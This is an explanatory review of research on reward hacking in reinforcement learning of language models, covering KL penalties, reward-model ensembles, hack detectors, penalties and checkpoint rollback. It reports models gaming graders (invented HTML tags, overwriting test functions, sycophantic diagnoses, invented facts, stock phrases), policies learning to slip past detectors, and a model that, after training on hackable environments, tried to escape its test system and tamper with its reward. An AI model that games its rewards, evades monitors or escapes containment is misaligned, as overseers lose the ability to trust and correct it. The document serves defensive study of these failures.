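A developer can estimate the required correlation, ρ, by having people rate a sample of the reference policy's answers. This makes ρ easier to obtain than the angle between rewards used in the stopping rule by Karwowski and colleagues. According to the theory, the developer should then subtract λ√χ² from the proxy reward, where λ is √(1 − ρ²) times the standard deviation of the proxy reward.

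The chi-squared penalty punishes rare outputs much more heavily than the KL penalty does. A policy that always uses an exploit with a reference probability of one in 1,000 has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats and a χ² of 999. If the exploit is a thousand times rarer, the KL divergence doubles, but χ² rises to 999,999. Even the square root of χ² increases by a factor of about 32.

The theoretical λ is therefore impractical for long training runs. Since χ² is at least e^KL − 1, a policy 10 nats from the reference policy has a χ² of at least 22,000. At a correlation of 0.8, the guarantee then requires a proxy gain of about 89 standard deviations. In their chatbot experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues also tried values of λ as low as 0.0001 times the proxy's standard deviation, for which the theorem gives no useful guarantee.

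In that experiment, a larger reward model supplied the true reward. The reference policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16. Training with the best KL penalty scored 16.81, and training with the best chi-squared penalty scored 16.94. These are medians of five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.27 for the KL penalty and 0.07 for the chi-squared penalty. Both penalties prevented a large drop in true reward, but the difference between them is too small to show that chi-squared is better. The more useful advantages of the chi-squared penalty were steadier results and good performance over a wider range of coefficients.

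For agents that act over many steps, what the penalty compares may matter more than which divergence it uses. The usual KL penalty compares the actions that two policies take in the same situation, but small changes in action can add up to very different situations. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step let the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range. Training with a penalty on differences in actions did not improve on the reference policy, but training with a penalty on differences in how often the policies reached each situation did. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two penalties are equivalent. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for language models that use tools or hold long conversations.

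### What current reasoning training does

Developers of reasoning models disagree about whether to keep the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues report that recent work with rule-based rewards has generally dropped it, citing GLM-4.5 and Olmo, while the developers of Kimi kept it for stability. According to the 2024 survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, most of the papers it covers include a KL term.

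Those who drop the penalty usually argue that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long reasoning. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) reply in *Scaling Up RL* that this often applies to models fresh from pre-training. Their team at NVIDIA started from a 1.5B model that already wrote coherent reasoning, and kept a penalty with a β of 0.0001. In a comparison of training methods, this small penalty slowed the decline in entropy. Without it, entropy fell sharply early in the run and left the policy with too little variety to learn from.

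A penalty this weak cannot do much to prevent reward hacking. At a β of 0.0001, a reward of 1 offsets the penalty on 10,000 nats of KL divergence, which is more than one nat per token even for a response at the roughly 8,000-token limit used for most of the training. Liu and colleagues did not measure hacking, but in one stage the policy began repeating its answers and failing to finish. They responded by changing the reward to penalise unfinished responses.

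Ackermann and colleagues tested more directly what happens without a penalty. They trained Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and checked correctness with either an answer key or a 1.5B-parameter judge model. The judge model was given the correct answer and produced a score from 1 to 5. The table shows real accuracy on test problems.

| Source of reward | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
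|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Answer key | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Judging model | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Judging model | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

When rewards came from an answer key, removing the KL penalty did no harm and helped the smaller model considerably. When they came from a judging model, the larger policy trained without the penalty ended with almost no correct answers. Policies trained without a penalty had learned to fool the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags.

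The collapse of the 1.5B model is a single result, whereas the 0.5B figures average three runs. Stopping early also remains a possible remedy, because accuracy in the 0.5B run with the judge and no penalty peaked quite early, and a checkpoint from before the end would have been better than the final one. Still, the results suggest that a developer with a reliable answer key can probably drop the penalty, but one who relies on a judging model should keep it or check real accuracy often enough to stop in time.

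### Resetting the reference policy

A KL penalty with a fixed reference policy can eventually halt learning. As the policy moves away from the reference, the penalty grows until it outweighs the remaining gains in reward. One remedy is to replace the reference with a recent copy of the policy, which resets the divergence to zero.

Liu and colleagues reset the reference policy and the optimiser together when scores on held-out problems fell sharply or stopped improving. When they extended the first stage of training, the score on Codeforces programming problems dropped suddenly. After a reset, validation scores continued to improve. Because they reset both at once, the result does not show how much each reset contributed.

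Resetting the reference policy also weakens the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues show that if training reaches the optimum each time, k rounds with penalty β lead to the same policy as one round with penalty β/k. In the example with the exploit, a first round with β = 2 raises the exploit's share from 0.1% to 13%. After a reset, a second round with the same β raises it to 96%, the same share that a single round with β = 1 would produce.

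In practice, resets can do better than this calculation predicts. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and measured how often a gold reward model preferred the models' summaries to reference summaries.

| Model | Fixed reference policy | Reference policy with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
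| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For Pythia 1B, they also tried weaker penalties without resets, and none matched the result with resets. They think the benefit comes from continuing to train for a while after the reward has levelled off. During that time, the updates became smaller and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's outputs, so the next round started with a better proxy. Continuing to train in this way takes many more steps. The benefit did not carry over to the instruction-following task, where resets changed the win rate from 16.9% to 17.4% for the 0.5B model, from 27.6% to 27.1% for the 1.5B model and from 52.8% to 49.2% for the 3B model.

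If the policy is already hacking when the developer resets the reference, the penalty will pull it back towards the hack. Developers should therefore check for hacking before each reset, as they would before choosing a checkpoint. They should also keep measuring the KL divergence from the original model, because the divergence from the new reference doesn't include the earlier drift.

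## Reward-model ensembles compared with a single model and a KL penalty

A KL penalty keeps the policy near the reference policy but does not correct the reward model's errors. An ensemble is meant to reduce those errors. The developer trains several reward models and combines their scores into one reward, in the hope that when one model scores a bad answer too highly, the others will not.

### Building an ensemble and combining the scores

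The usual method is to train the same network several times on the same comparisons. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, changed only the random seed, which determines the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. They gave every model all the data, because reward models trained on less of it performed worse. They then compared three ways of combining the scores:

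- the mean of all the scores
- the minimum, which is the lowest score that any model gives
- the mean − λ · variance, where the variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean and λ sets how heavily disagreement counts against an answer

Suppose five models score two answers:

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 · variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
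| B | 1, 1, 1, 1, 9 | 2.6 | 1 | −2.5 |

B has the higher mean because its single score of 9 outweighs its four low ones. The minimum and the variance-penalised score both rank A first, the latter for any λ above 0.06. But if all five models overrate B and give it a 9, its mean and minimum are both 9 and its variance is zero, so B ranks first under every rule.

The two conservative rules can also reject good answers. If four models score an answer 4 and the fifth scores it 0, its minimum is 0 and its variance-penalised score is 1.9, so it ranks below A under both rules. If the fifth model is wrong, that ranking is a mistake. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) also tested the median, which is 4 for this answer and 1 for B, so a single wrong score in either direction does not distort it.

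The minimum and the variance work only if the models' scores are comparable. Training on comparisons determines only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. One model could therefore score every answer to a prompt ten points higher than the others and still predict the same preferences. The mean would rank the answers as before, but the minimum would almost never come from that model, and the variance would be large for every answer. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small penalty to reward-model training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero. The best λ also depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling them all doubles the mean but quadruples the variance.

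### Five proxies and a smaller KL penalty

Coste and colleagues adapted Gao and colleagues' experiment, using a 7B reward model as the gold standard. The policy had 1.4B parameters and the main proxy reward models had only 44M, which is very small by present standards. The gold model labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, and Coste and colleagues reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. They trained five proxies on this data and optimised the policy with 3,000 steps of PPO or with best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500.

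In PPO runs without a KL penalty, using the ensemble's minimum score or penalising its variance reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it, with no notable loss of gold reward. A single proxy reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation, and the policy lost a significant amount of gold reward. At every penalty strength tested, both ensemble methods matched or beat the average result for a single proxy.

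In best-of-n sampling, neither conservative rule led to overoptimisation, but taking the mean did when the labels were noisy. Ensembles of four and five models performed about equally well, and noticeably better than ensembles of three. The conservative rules still helped when the proxies had 1.3B parameters, almost as many as the policy.

The experiment favoured ensembles in one respect because the labels were reversed at random. Unlike a shared human preference for long answers, these errors didn't consistently reward any particular feature.

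### Different fine-tuning or different pre-training

Eisenstein and colleagues at Google studied three tasks. They used human comparisons for two of them, summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. The third task was to write summaries that are factually consistent with their source. The team also tested whether it matters how early the members of an ensemble diverge. At each of three sizes, up to 3B parameters, they pre-trained five T5 models that differed only in random seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave them 25 reward models for each task and size. A *pretrain ensemble* combines five models with different pre-training seeds, and a *finetune ensemble* combines five that share their pre-training.

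The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons. The largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pre-training each chose the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. Similar test accuracy therefore does not mean that two reward models will lead to similar policies.

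When one of the largest reward models was used alone to select the best of many Reddit summaries, the selected summaries beat the reference policy's on 85.3% of prompts, as scored by a still larger reward model. The win rate was 87.3% with a finetune ensemble that averaged its members' scores, and 90% with a pretrain ensemble. Pretrain ensembles also gave the best balance of reward and KL divergence in PPO training. The larger reward model's score fell during many runs with single models and some with finetune ensembles. With pretrain ensembles, it fell only when the members were the smallest models. Evaluation with PaLM 2, which had not been trained on the same comparisons, showed more reward hacking than evaluation with the larger reward model.

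The choice of combination rule mattered less than in Coste's experiment. The mean usually performed best or close to it, and the minimum performed worse overall, although conservative rules did slightly better with smaller models on Reddit summaries. One possible reason is that conservative rules help only where the models disagree, and in this experiment all the models shared many of their errors.

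### Errors that all the models share

Eisenstein and colleagues followed several such errors during training with pretrain ensembles. In the comparison data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected assistant answers were lists. After training with the ensemble, roughly half of the policy's answers were lists, and the same happened with three of its five members used individually. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied about twice as much text from the post. When the reward was for factual consistency, the policy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. Such summaries are harder to get wrong but less informative. Ensembles helped little on this task, probably because every member gave high scores to the same simple strategy.

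The researchers' explanation is that reward models trained on the same data differ mostly on close decisions. Prolonged training moves the policy far from that data, where the reward models may all extend the same pattern in the same wrong direction.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much shared errors limit an ensemble. In the simplest case, each model's error is the sum of a part common to all the models, with variance S, and an independent part of its own, with variance I. For k models,

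variance of the mean score's error = S + I/k

More models reduce the second term but not the first. If S and I are both 0.5, the variance is 1 for one model, 0.6 for five and 0.525 for twenty. Afrin and Shihab also prove that if the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the best of K answers is overrated on average by at most

√(2 · variance · ln K)

apart from any constant error that affects all answers to a prompt equally. With these numbers, five models lower the limit by 23%, and no number of models can lower it by more than 29%.

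An ensemble's scores alone cannot show whether its models share an error. If five models all give an answer a 9, the answer may deserve it, or all five may overrate it. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the scores can distinguish these cases without further assumptions, so the developer needs an outside measure of quality.

### The cost, and cheaper ensembles

Five reward models take five times as much memory as one and five times as much computation to score each rollout. At two bytes per parameter, a 7B model takes 14 GB, so five take 70 GB before counting the policy. Training members that differ only in fine-tuning takes relatively little compute, but a pretrain ensemble also requires several pre-training runs.

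A multi-head reward model is much smaller than an ensemble of separate models because its output layers, or heads, share one main network. Each head calculates its own score from the same activations. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, compared three heads on one 1.3B network with three separate 1.3B reward models. In both cases, they trained a 1.3B policy on the minimum score and measured gold reward with a 6.7B model. With one ordinary reward model, gold reward rose and then fell, as usual. The multi-head model avoided this decline and reached a gold reward similar to the full ensemble's. It also needed only one pass over the comparison data, while the separate models had three.

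The result is promising, but it comes from one task and one family of small models. Ahmed and colleagues used three members because they understood earlier work to show no benefit from more, although Coste and colleagues had found that four worked noticeably better. The heads also share nearly all their weights, so if the main network does not represent a difference between two answers, no head can use it.

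Another approach is to freeze the main network and give each member a set of small trainable matrices, a technique called LoRA. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles were more effective against reward hacking than multiple heads. It also describes weight averaging, which averages the parameters of several reward models into one. In the work it cites, this made scores more reliable on outputs unlike the training data. The averaged model needs no more resources to run than a single model, but it produces only one score, so a developer can't take a minimum or measure disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that research on both methods had covered only models with shared pre-training. The methods therefore save resources partly by giving up differences in pre-training, the kind of variety that helped most in their experiments.

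### Later tests with newer models

The studies by Coste and Ahmed compared an ensemble with a single reward model the size of one member, so the ensemble had more parameters in total. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared one reward model with three smaller ones that together were about the same size. They used the variance-penalised score for the ensemble and trained Pythia and Qwen2.5 policies with a variant of GRPO. The table gives the share of prompts on which a gold reward model or GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the policy's answer to a human-written one.

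| Task | Policy | Before reinforcement learning | One reward model | Three smaller reward models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% |
| Reddit summaries | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% |
| Reddit summaries | Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% |
| Reddit summaries | Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% |
| AlpacaFarm instructions | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% |
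| AlpacaFarm instructions | Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% |

The ensemble did worse than the single model in all four summarising runs, by 7 to 26 points. It did better in both AlpacaFarm runs, but only because training against the single model made those policies worse than they were at the start, while the ensemble kept them at about their original level. Training steps took almost the same time with either reward.

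Gao and colleagues found that smaller reward models overoptimise sooner, which probably explains some of the ensemble's losses. It does not explain the result for Pythia 1B, where larger ensemble members did not help. Four of the six ensemble results also come from single runs. Even so, a developer with a fixed amount of memory should not assume that several small reward models are better than one large one.

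Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested a panel of judging models. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For each solution, the judges estimated the probability that the answer to "Is the answer correct?" was "Yes". When the policy judged its own solutions, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. After much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, and solutions filled with repeated answers and empty phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

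The researchers then used four judges: the policy itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training because the policy learned stock phrases that most judges accepted.

This happened even though the combination rule was fairly conservative. The reward was the average of the judges' log probabilities, so one very low probability could reduce it a great deal. If three judges give 99% and the fourth gives 0.1%, the ordinary average is 74%, but averaging the logarithms gives the same reward as if every judge had given 18%. The collapse therefore suggests that few judges scored the stock phrases very low.

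Showing the judge the true answers to a small share of the training prompts worked much better than adding more judges. In a separate run, Rentschler and Roberts did this for 1% of the prompts, and accuracy fell only slightly late in training. With 10%, accuracy remained stable.

Panels also have limits when no training is involved. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the panel of nine judges was right on 77.7% of items in one language-understanding test, while the best single judge was right on 84.2%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved, even with access to the correct answers. The first five judges supplied about 90% of the panel's effective independence.

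Afrin and Shihab had five automatic judges choose among 32 answers to each of 120 GSM8K problems. Selecting by the judges' mean score gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, compared with 10.8% for both the minimum and a variance-penalised score, and 7.5% for the best single judge. None of the alternatives differed reliably from the mean. Perfect selection would have achieved 36.7%, but the judges had few correct answers to choose from because the small model that wrote them was right in only 3% of its attempts.

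### Disagreement as an alarm

An ensemble produces several scores for every rollout, so the developer can also monitor how much they differ. In Coste's PPO runs that used the mean score as the reward, the variance between models almost tripled with clean labels and rose about 2.5-fold with noisy ones. We would expect this if the policy was finding outputs that only some of the models overrated. When the reward included a variance penalty with λ = 0.1, the variance rose by only about 20% with noisy labels.

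That smaller rise in variance doesn't necessarily mean less reward hacking, because the policy could also keep the variance low by exploiting errors that all five models shared. As with the Auditor, a developer who wants to use the models to detect reward hacking should keep some of them out of the reward.

Eisenstein and colleagues measured disagreement by having pairs of reward models rank five summaries of each post every 2,000 training steps. Because they compared rankings, a model that scored every summary of a post too high did not affect the result. The rankings became less similar during training, especially with a weak KL penalty. Models with different pre-training also agreed less than models with the same pre-training, so differently pre-trained models are better monitors.

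Disagreement measures only the part of the error that differs between models. In Afrin and Shihab's simplest case, the expected variance between k models is I · (k − 1)/k, which does not depend on S. The table compares two invented ensembles of five models, with every model equally inaccurate on its own.

| Shared error (S) | Individual error (I) | Expected disagreement | Variance of the mean score's error |
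|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

The models in the lower row disagree a tenth as much, but their mean score is much less accurate. Real judges can also agree on a wrong answer. On one test in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the panel's unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, whereas unanimous verdicts from independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Afrin and Shihab also cite earlier work on language reward models by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving, who found that an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its error.

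Neither Coste's nor Eisenstein's experiment tested an alarm threshold, so they do not show how many alarms would be false or how early a warning would come. A rise in disagreement, like a rise in MOP, can be harmless and is best treated as a reason to run a full evaluation. Scheduled evaluations are still needed when disagreement is low.

### Ensembles and early stopping

None of these studies compares an ensemble directly with early stopping. Coste and colleagues report that ensembles improved best-of-n results by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. But these figures compare results at n = 12,500, where single reward models had already been overoptimised. A developer using a single model could have chosen a smaller n and lost less reward, so the ensemble's advantage over well-timed early stopping would be smaller.

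The PPO experiments in Eisenstein et al. provide indirect evidence in favour of ensembles. Across KL penalties of different strengths, policies trained with pretrain ensembles matched or beat those trained with single reward models while staying closer to the reference policy. But the experiments varied the penalty, not the stopping time, and the two are not always interchangeable.

Ono and colleagues compared early stopping with their own method, which gives less weight to rollouts whose advantage would change sign after a small change to the reward model's output layer. For Pythia 1B with a single reward model and a KL coefficient of 0.01, gold reward peaked at about 100 nats. Stopping at that peak would still have given less gold reward than their method did. They did not compare early stopping with the ensemble. In the same setting, however, the ensemble's final policy was worse than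 the model before reinforcement learning, so stopping the single-model run at its peak would almost certainly have been better.

The mathematics runs are also evidence for stopping training early rather than using a panel. Rentschler and Roberts note that stopping based on real accuracy can avoid the collapse, which their panel did not prevent. However, stopping does not fix the judge's weakness, and here it required problems with known answers. A fair test of the two methods would keep the best checkpoint from each run, chosen with the same evaluation, and give the single reward model as much memory and computation as the whole ensemble.

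## Changing the training run instead of ending it

Stopping early gives up whatever the policy could still have learned. If a detector can identify the hacked rollouts, the developer can instead lower their reward or drop them from the update. The developer can also fix the flaw that let those rollouts earn high reward and resume from an earlier checkpoint.

### What each change does to the gradient

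In GRPO, a rollout's advantage depends on the other scores in its group, so changing the reward for a hack also changes the advantages of honest answers. Suppose a group of sixteen rollouts contains two honest solutions and two hacks, which all score 1, and twelve failures, which score 0. If a detector finds both hacks, the advantages are:

| Treatment of the hacks | Honest solution | Hack | Failure |
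|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Reward lowered to 0 | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Reward lowered to −1 | +2.00 | −2.00 | 0 |
| Dropped from the group | +2.45 | None | −0.41 |

If hacks keep their original reward, the update reinforces them as strongly as honest solutions. Lowering a hack's reward to 0 makes it no better than a failure, and lowering it to −1 makes it the worst result in the group. Dropping a hacked rollout removes it from the update, so the rollout pushes the policy neither towards the exploit nor directly away from it.

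The choice matters most on problems the policy cannot yet solve without hacking. Suppose the group contains two hacks and fourteen failures. If the developer drops the hacks or lowers their reward to 0, all the rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from the group. If the developer lowers their reward to −1, each hack gets an advantage of −2.65 and each failure gets +0.38. The policy learns to avoid the exploit, but it also becomes slightly more likely to repeat its wrong answers.

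A developer can also leave the rewards alone and change the advantages calculated from them. In the first row of the table, lowering a hack's advantage from +1.73 to −1.73 would leave the honest solutions at +1.73. *When Reward Hacking Rebounds* (Wu and Tang, 2026) studied coding tasks in which a model can rewrite the code that evaluates it. According to *SimHack*, Wu and Tang's method adjusts advantages using signals from the model's internal representations.

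### Repairing the environment and going back

Penalizing or dropping detected hacks leaves the loophole open, so any hack the detector misses still earns full reward. Repairing the environment (the tasks and the procedure that scores them) removes the reward for a hack whether or not a detector notices it.

However, repair alone may not undo what the policy has already learned. If every rollout in a group uses the exploit, they all score 0 after the repair, so every advantage is still zero and the group provides no learning signal. Resuming from a checkpoint saved before the exploit spread avoids this problem, but the developer has to repeat the training done since then. If the odds of an exploit double every ten steps, going back 50 steps divides them by 32.

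In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reports that in February 2026 it discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its Claude Mythos Preview model after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also exploited a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic resumed training from a checkpoint that predated this behaviour and changed the environments so that the model would not learn it again.

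Repairs take a lot of staff time. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them, and people had to review each one that the automated checks flagged. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after fixing them. Reviewers also dismissed some correct alarms as false, which left faulty environments in training longer than necessary.

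Anthropic also tested what happens without these repairs by training a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had hacked or reviewers had found hackable. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its isolated test system and attack other computers, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. Reward hacking can therefore affect behaviour well beyond the tasks where the model learned it. However, the experiment used only faulty environments, so it does not measure the harm from a few of them in an otherwise sound run.

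### The experiments on Qwen3-4B

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, compares remedies on two tasks that lead the small model Qwen3-4B to hack. One is a set of programming problems from the website LeetCode. A program earns 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling. The prompt includes the name of the function that runs the tests, and the policy can replace that function by defining its own with the same name.

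In the other task, the policy answers patients' medical questions. At the end of each question, the patient suggests a diagnosis, which is wrong half the time. The policy earns a reward of 1 for agreeing with a physician's answer and 0.5 for a wrong answer that agrees with the patient. A correct answer always earns the most, but the policy initially gets only about 25% of the training questions right. Without the patients' suggestions, it would average about 0.25, whereas agreeing with every patient earns an average of 0.75. Sycophancy is therefore a much easier way to raise the reward than learning medicine.

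The workshop paper tested penalties on detected hacks and *inoculation prompting*, in which the developer invites the policy to hack in the training prompt and later removes the invitation, hoping the hacking will disappear with it. The best interventions performed about as well as training without a loophole and did not significantly increase hacking.

An early round of the coding experiment, with three runs per setting, tested penalties and dropping with a perfect detector. Without intervention, the trained policy hacked about 79% of the test problems. Penalties reduced this to about 0%, and dropping reduced it to 0.9%. With dropping, the policy tried to replace the test function more and more often, although no successful hack contributed to the updates. Inoculation prompting worked in some runs and failed almost completely in others.

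Detectors that developers could use in practice did much worse. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* repeated the coding experiment with ten runs per setting. The detectors were a judging model and a *probe*, which is a small network that reads the policy's activations. The researchers trained the probe on examples of deception and similar behaviour from other tasks. They counted a run as hacking if hacks came to outnumber correct answers or if correct answers almost disappeared.

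The policy hacked the reward in all ten runs without a detector and in most of the runs with penalties. With the judge, the final policy solved slightly more test problems than it had before training, but far fewer than a policy trained without the loophole. With the probe, it solved slightly fewer than before training.

The researchers then lowered the detectors' alarm threshold to catch more hacks and replaced some difficult training problems with easier ones. They also chose a stronger judging model, and with the probe they dropped flagged rollouts instead of penalising them. On the medical task, the improved judge lowered the rate of sycophantic answers by 23.2 points compared with no detector, without reducing performance. The improved probe lowered the rate by 22.4 points but also reduced performance by 1.2 points. Both brought sycophancy down to about the level of a policy trained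 without the loophole.

In a third task, the policy wrote one-paragraph biographies. The reward combined the amount of detail (counted twice), the share of correct facts and the quality of the writing. The policy learned to invent facts. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | Detail | Correctness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
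| Equal weights for all three scores | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Double weight for detail, no detector | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Double weight, original judge | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Double weight, improved judge | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Double weight, improved probe | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.37 |

The researchers counted a biography as a hack if its detail score was above 0.70 and its correctness score was below 0.20. By this measure, the improved judge lowered the hacking rate by 86.2 points and almost eliminated hacking. But correctness reached only 0.32, compared with 0.49 when the reward gave all three scores equal weight. In this case, correcting the weights would have taken fewer resources and been more effective than adding a detector. The improved probe reduced hacking by only about 9 points. It caught 68% of the hacks in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during the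 run.

Easier problems reduced hacking on the coding task even without a detector. When the policy could initially solve 49% of the training problems instead of 20%, six of ten runs hacked instead of all ten, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. This is probably because honest solutions competed with the exploit in more groups. When the researchers extended the runs on easier problems from 400 to 800 steps, hacking and performance changed little, so the easier problems did more than delay hacking.

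*Countdown-Code* also compared several remedies on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that had learned some hacking during supervised fine-tuning. Penalties and inoculation prompting both brought hacking below 20%. Inoculation prompting worked faster, but the true reward fell early in training and only partly recovered. With penalties, the true reward recovered and kept improving, and larger penalties suppressed hacking more. Removing the hacked examples from the fine-tuning data kept hacking close to zero throughout reinforcement learning. When fine-tuning data is the source of the hacking, cleaning it once may be better than checking every rollout later.

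### How large a penalty has to be

A penalty works only if hacking earns less on average than an honest attempt. Suppose a detector catches a share r of hacks and wrongly flags a share f of honest attempts, and that each alarm costs P points. On the coding task, if the policy solves a problem honestly with probability s and every program compiles, the average rewards are

hack: 3.5 − rP

honest attempt: 0.5 + 3s − fP

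Honest attempts earn more if

P > 3(1 − s) / (r − f)

The original penalty was 3 points. A detector that is 90% accurate on both hacked and honest rollouts has an r of 0.9 and an f of 0.1. When hacking began to spread, the policy was solving about 35% of problems, so a hack earned 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt earned 1.25. But the hack still earns more on any problem that the policy solves less than 20% of the time. With 70% accuracy, that threshold rises to 60%. A developer can therefore also use a smaller penalty if the problems are easier.

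Increasing the penalty has risks. In the coding experiment, a penalty of 1.5 points did not reduce hacking. The strongest version subtracted up to 6 points in proportion to the detector's score, and in 40% of these runs the policy learned to give only wrong answers. A large penalty also makes each false alarm more damaging, because it makes the policy less likely to repeat a good answer.

False alarms do less harm when flagged rollouts are dropped rather than penalized, since dropping only wastes the honest rollout. In the early coding runs, performance was about 2.3 points higher with dropping than with penalties when the detectors were equally accurate. Missed hacks are a greater problem. Suppose 200 of 256 rollouts are hacks, and the detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. About 63 rollouts remain, and about ten of them are hacks. If the policy rarely solves the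 problems honestly, those ten account for most of the high scores and strongly influence the update.

A detector's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it will work during the run. In the ten-run coding experiment, the researchers simulated detectors by randomly reversing some of the correct labels. Those with 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as the real detectors, even when the real ones had been more accurate before training. Four judging models had similar accuracy before training, yet policies trained with two of them solved 19.4% and 12.7% of the test problems. A developer should therefore test a detector in short training runs before relying on it in a long one.

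### Keeping a second detector out of training

Training against a detector can teach a policy to hack in ways that the detector misses. If the number of alarms then falls, even to zero, the policy may be hacking less or the detector may be missing more of its hacks.

As with the Auditor in Adversarial Reward Auditing, the developer therefore needs a second detector that does not influence rewards, advantages or which rollouts are dropped. Suppose the first detector flags 20% of rollouts early in training and 5% later. If the second detector's rate also falls from 20% to 5%, hacking has probably declined. If the second still flags 20%, the first has probably become less reliable, and the developer should read some of the rollouts on which the two disagree.

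On coding tasks, the second detector could be a set of hidden tests, which are unlikely to make the same errors as a judging model. The developer should also avoid using the second detector to choose among many checkpoints or penalty settings. Repeatedly keeping the policy that triggers the fewest alarms favours policies whose hacks the detector misses, even if the detector never affects a training update.

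### Predicting hacking before a run

A developer can also reduce hacking by changing the plan for a run before it starts. *SimHack* (October 2026) simulates how hacking would develop under different orders of training prompts, learning rates and numbers of rollouts. It does not simulate the language model itself. For each prompt, it stores only the probabilities that the policy will give a correct answer, a hack or some other answer. A simulated training step works as follows:

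1. Select the prompts that the plan assigns to this step.
2. Draw the planned number of rollouts for each prompt from its stored probabilities.
3. Compare the rewards within each group, as GRPO does.
4. Use the results to update the probabilities for every prompt, including those outside the batch.

In simplified form, the update for each kind of answer is

new probability ∝ α · old probability + β

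followed by rescaling so that the three probabilities sum to one. The factor α strengthens or weakens behaviour that a prompt already produces, while β can add behaviour that the policy learned on other prompts. Both depend on the rollouts in the current batch.

Suppose the policy answers a prompt correctly 20% of the time, hacks 0.1% of the time and gives other answers the rest of the time. If α is 1.1 for correct answers, 2 for hacks and 1 for other answers, and β is 0.01 for hacks and 0 otherwise, the hacking rate rises to about 1.2% in one step. Without β, it would rise to only about 0.2%. An exploit can spread this way to prompts on which the policy has hardly ever used it.

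The researchers fitted these quantities to ten real runs of a 0.6B model and then simulated runs of a 4B model. They estimated the 4B model's initial behaviour on each prompt by sampling it before training. The full dataset contains 325 runs and more than 19.3 million rollouts, and took about 9,000 GPU hours to produce.

The simulator predicted the median onset with an average error of 11.3%. It also ranked the eight 4B set-ups well by how soon hacks would reach half of the rollouts, with a rank correlation of 0.85 between predicted and real onsets (1 would be a perfect ordering). Predictions from five real runs of each set-up reached only 0.67, probably because onset varies a lot between runs, which makes the median of five real runs much noisier than the median of 100 simulated ones.

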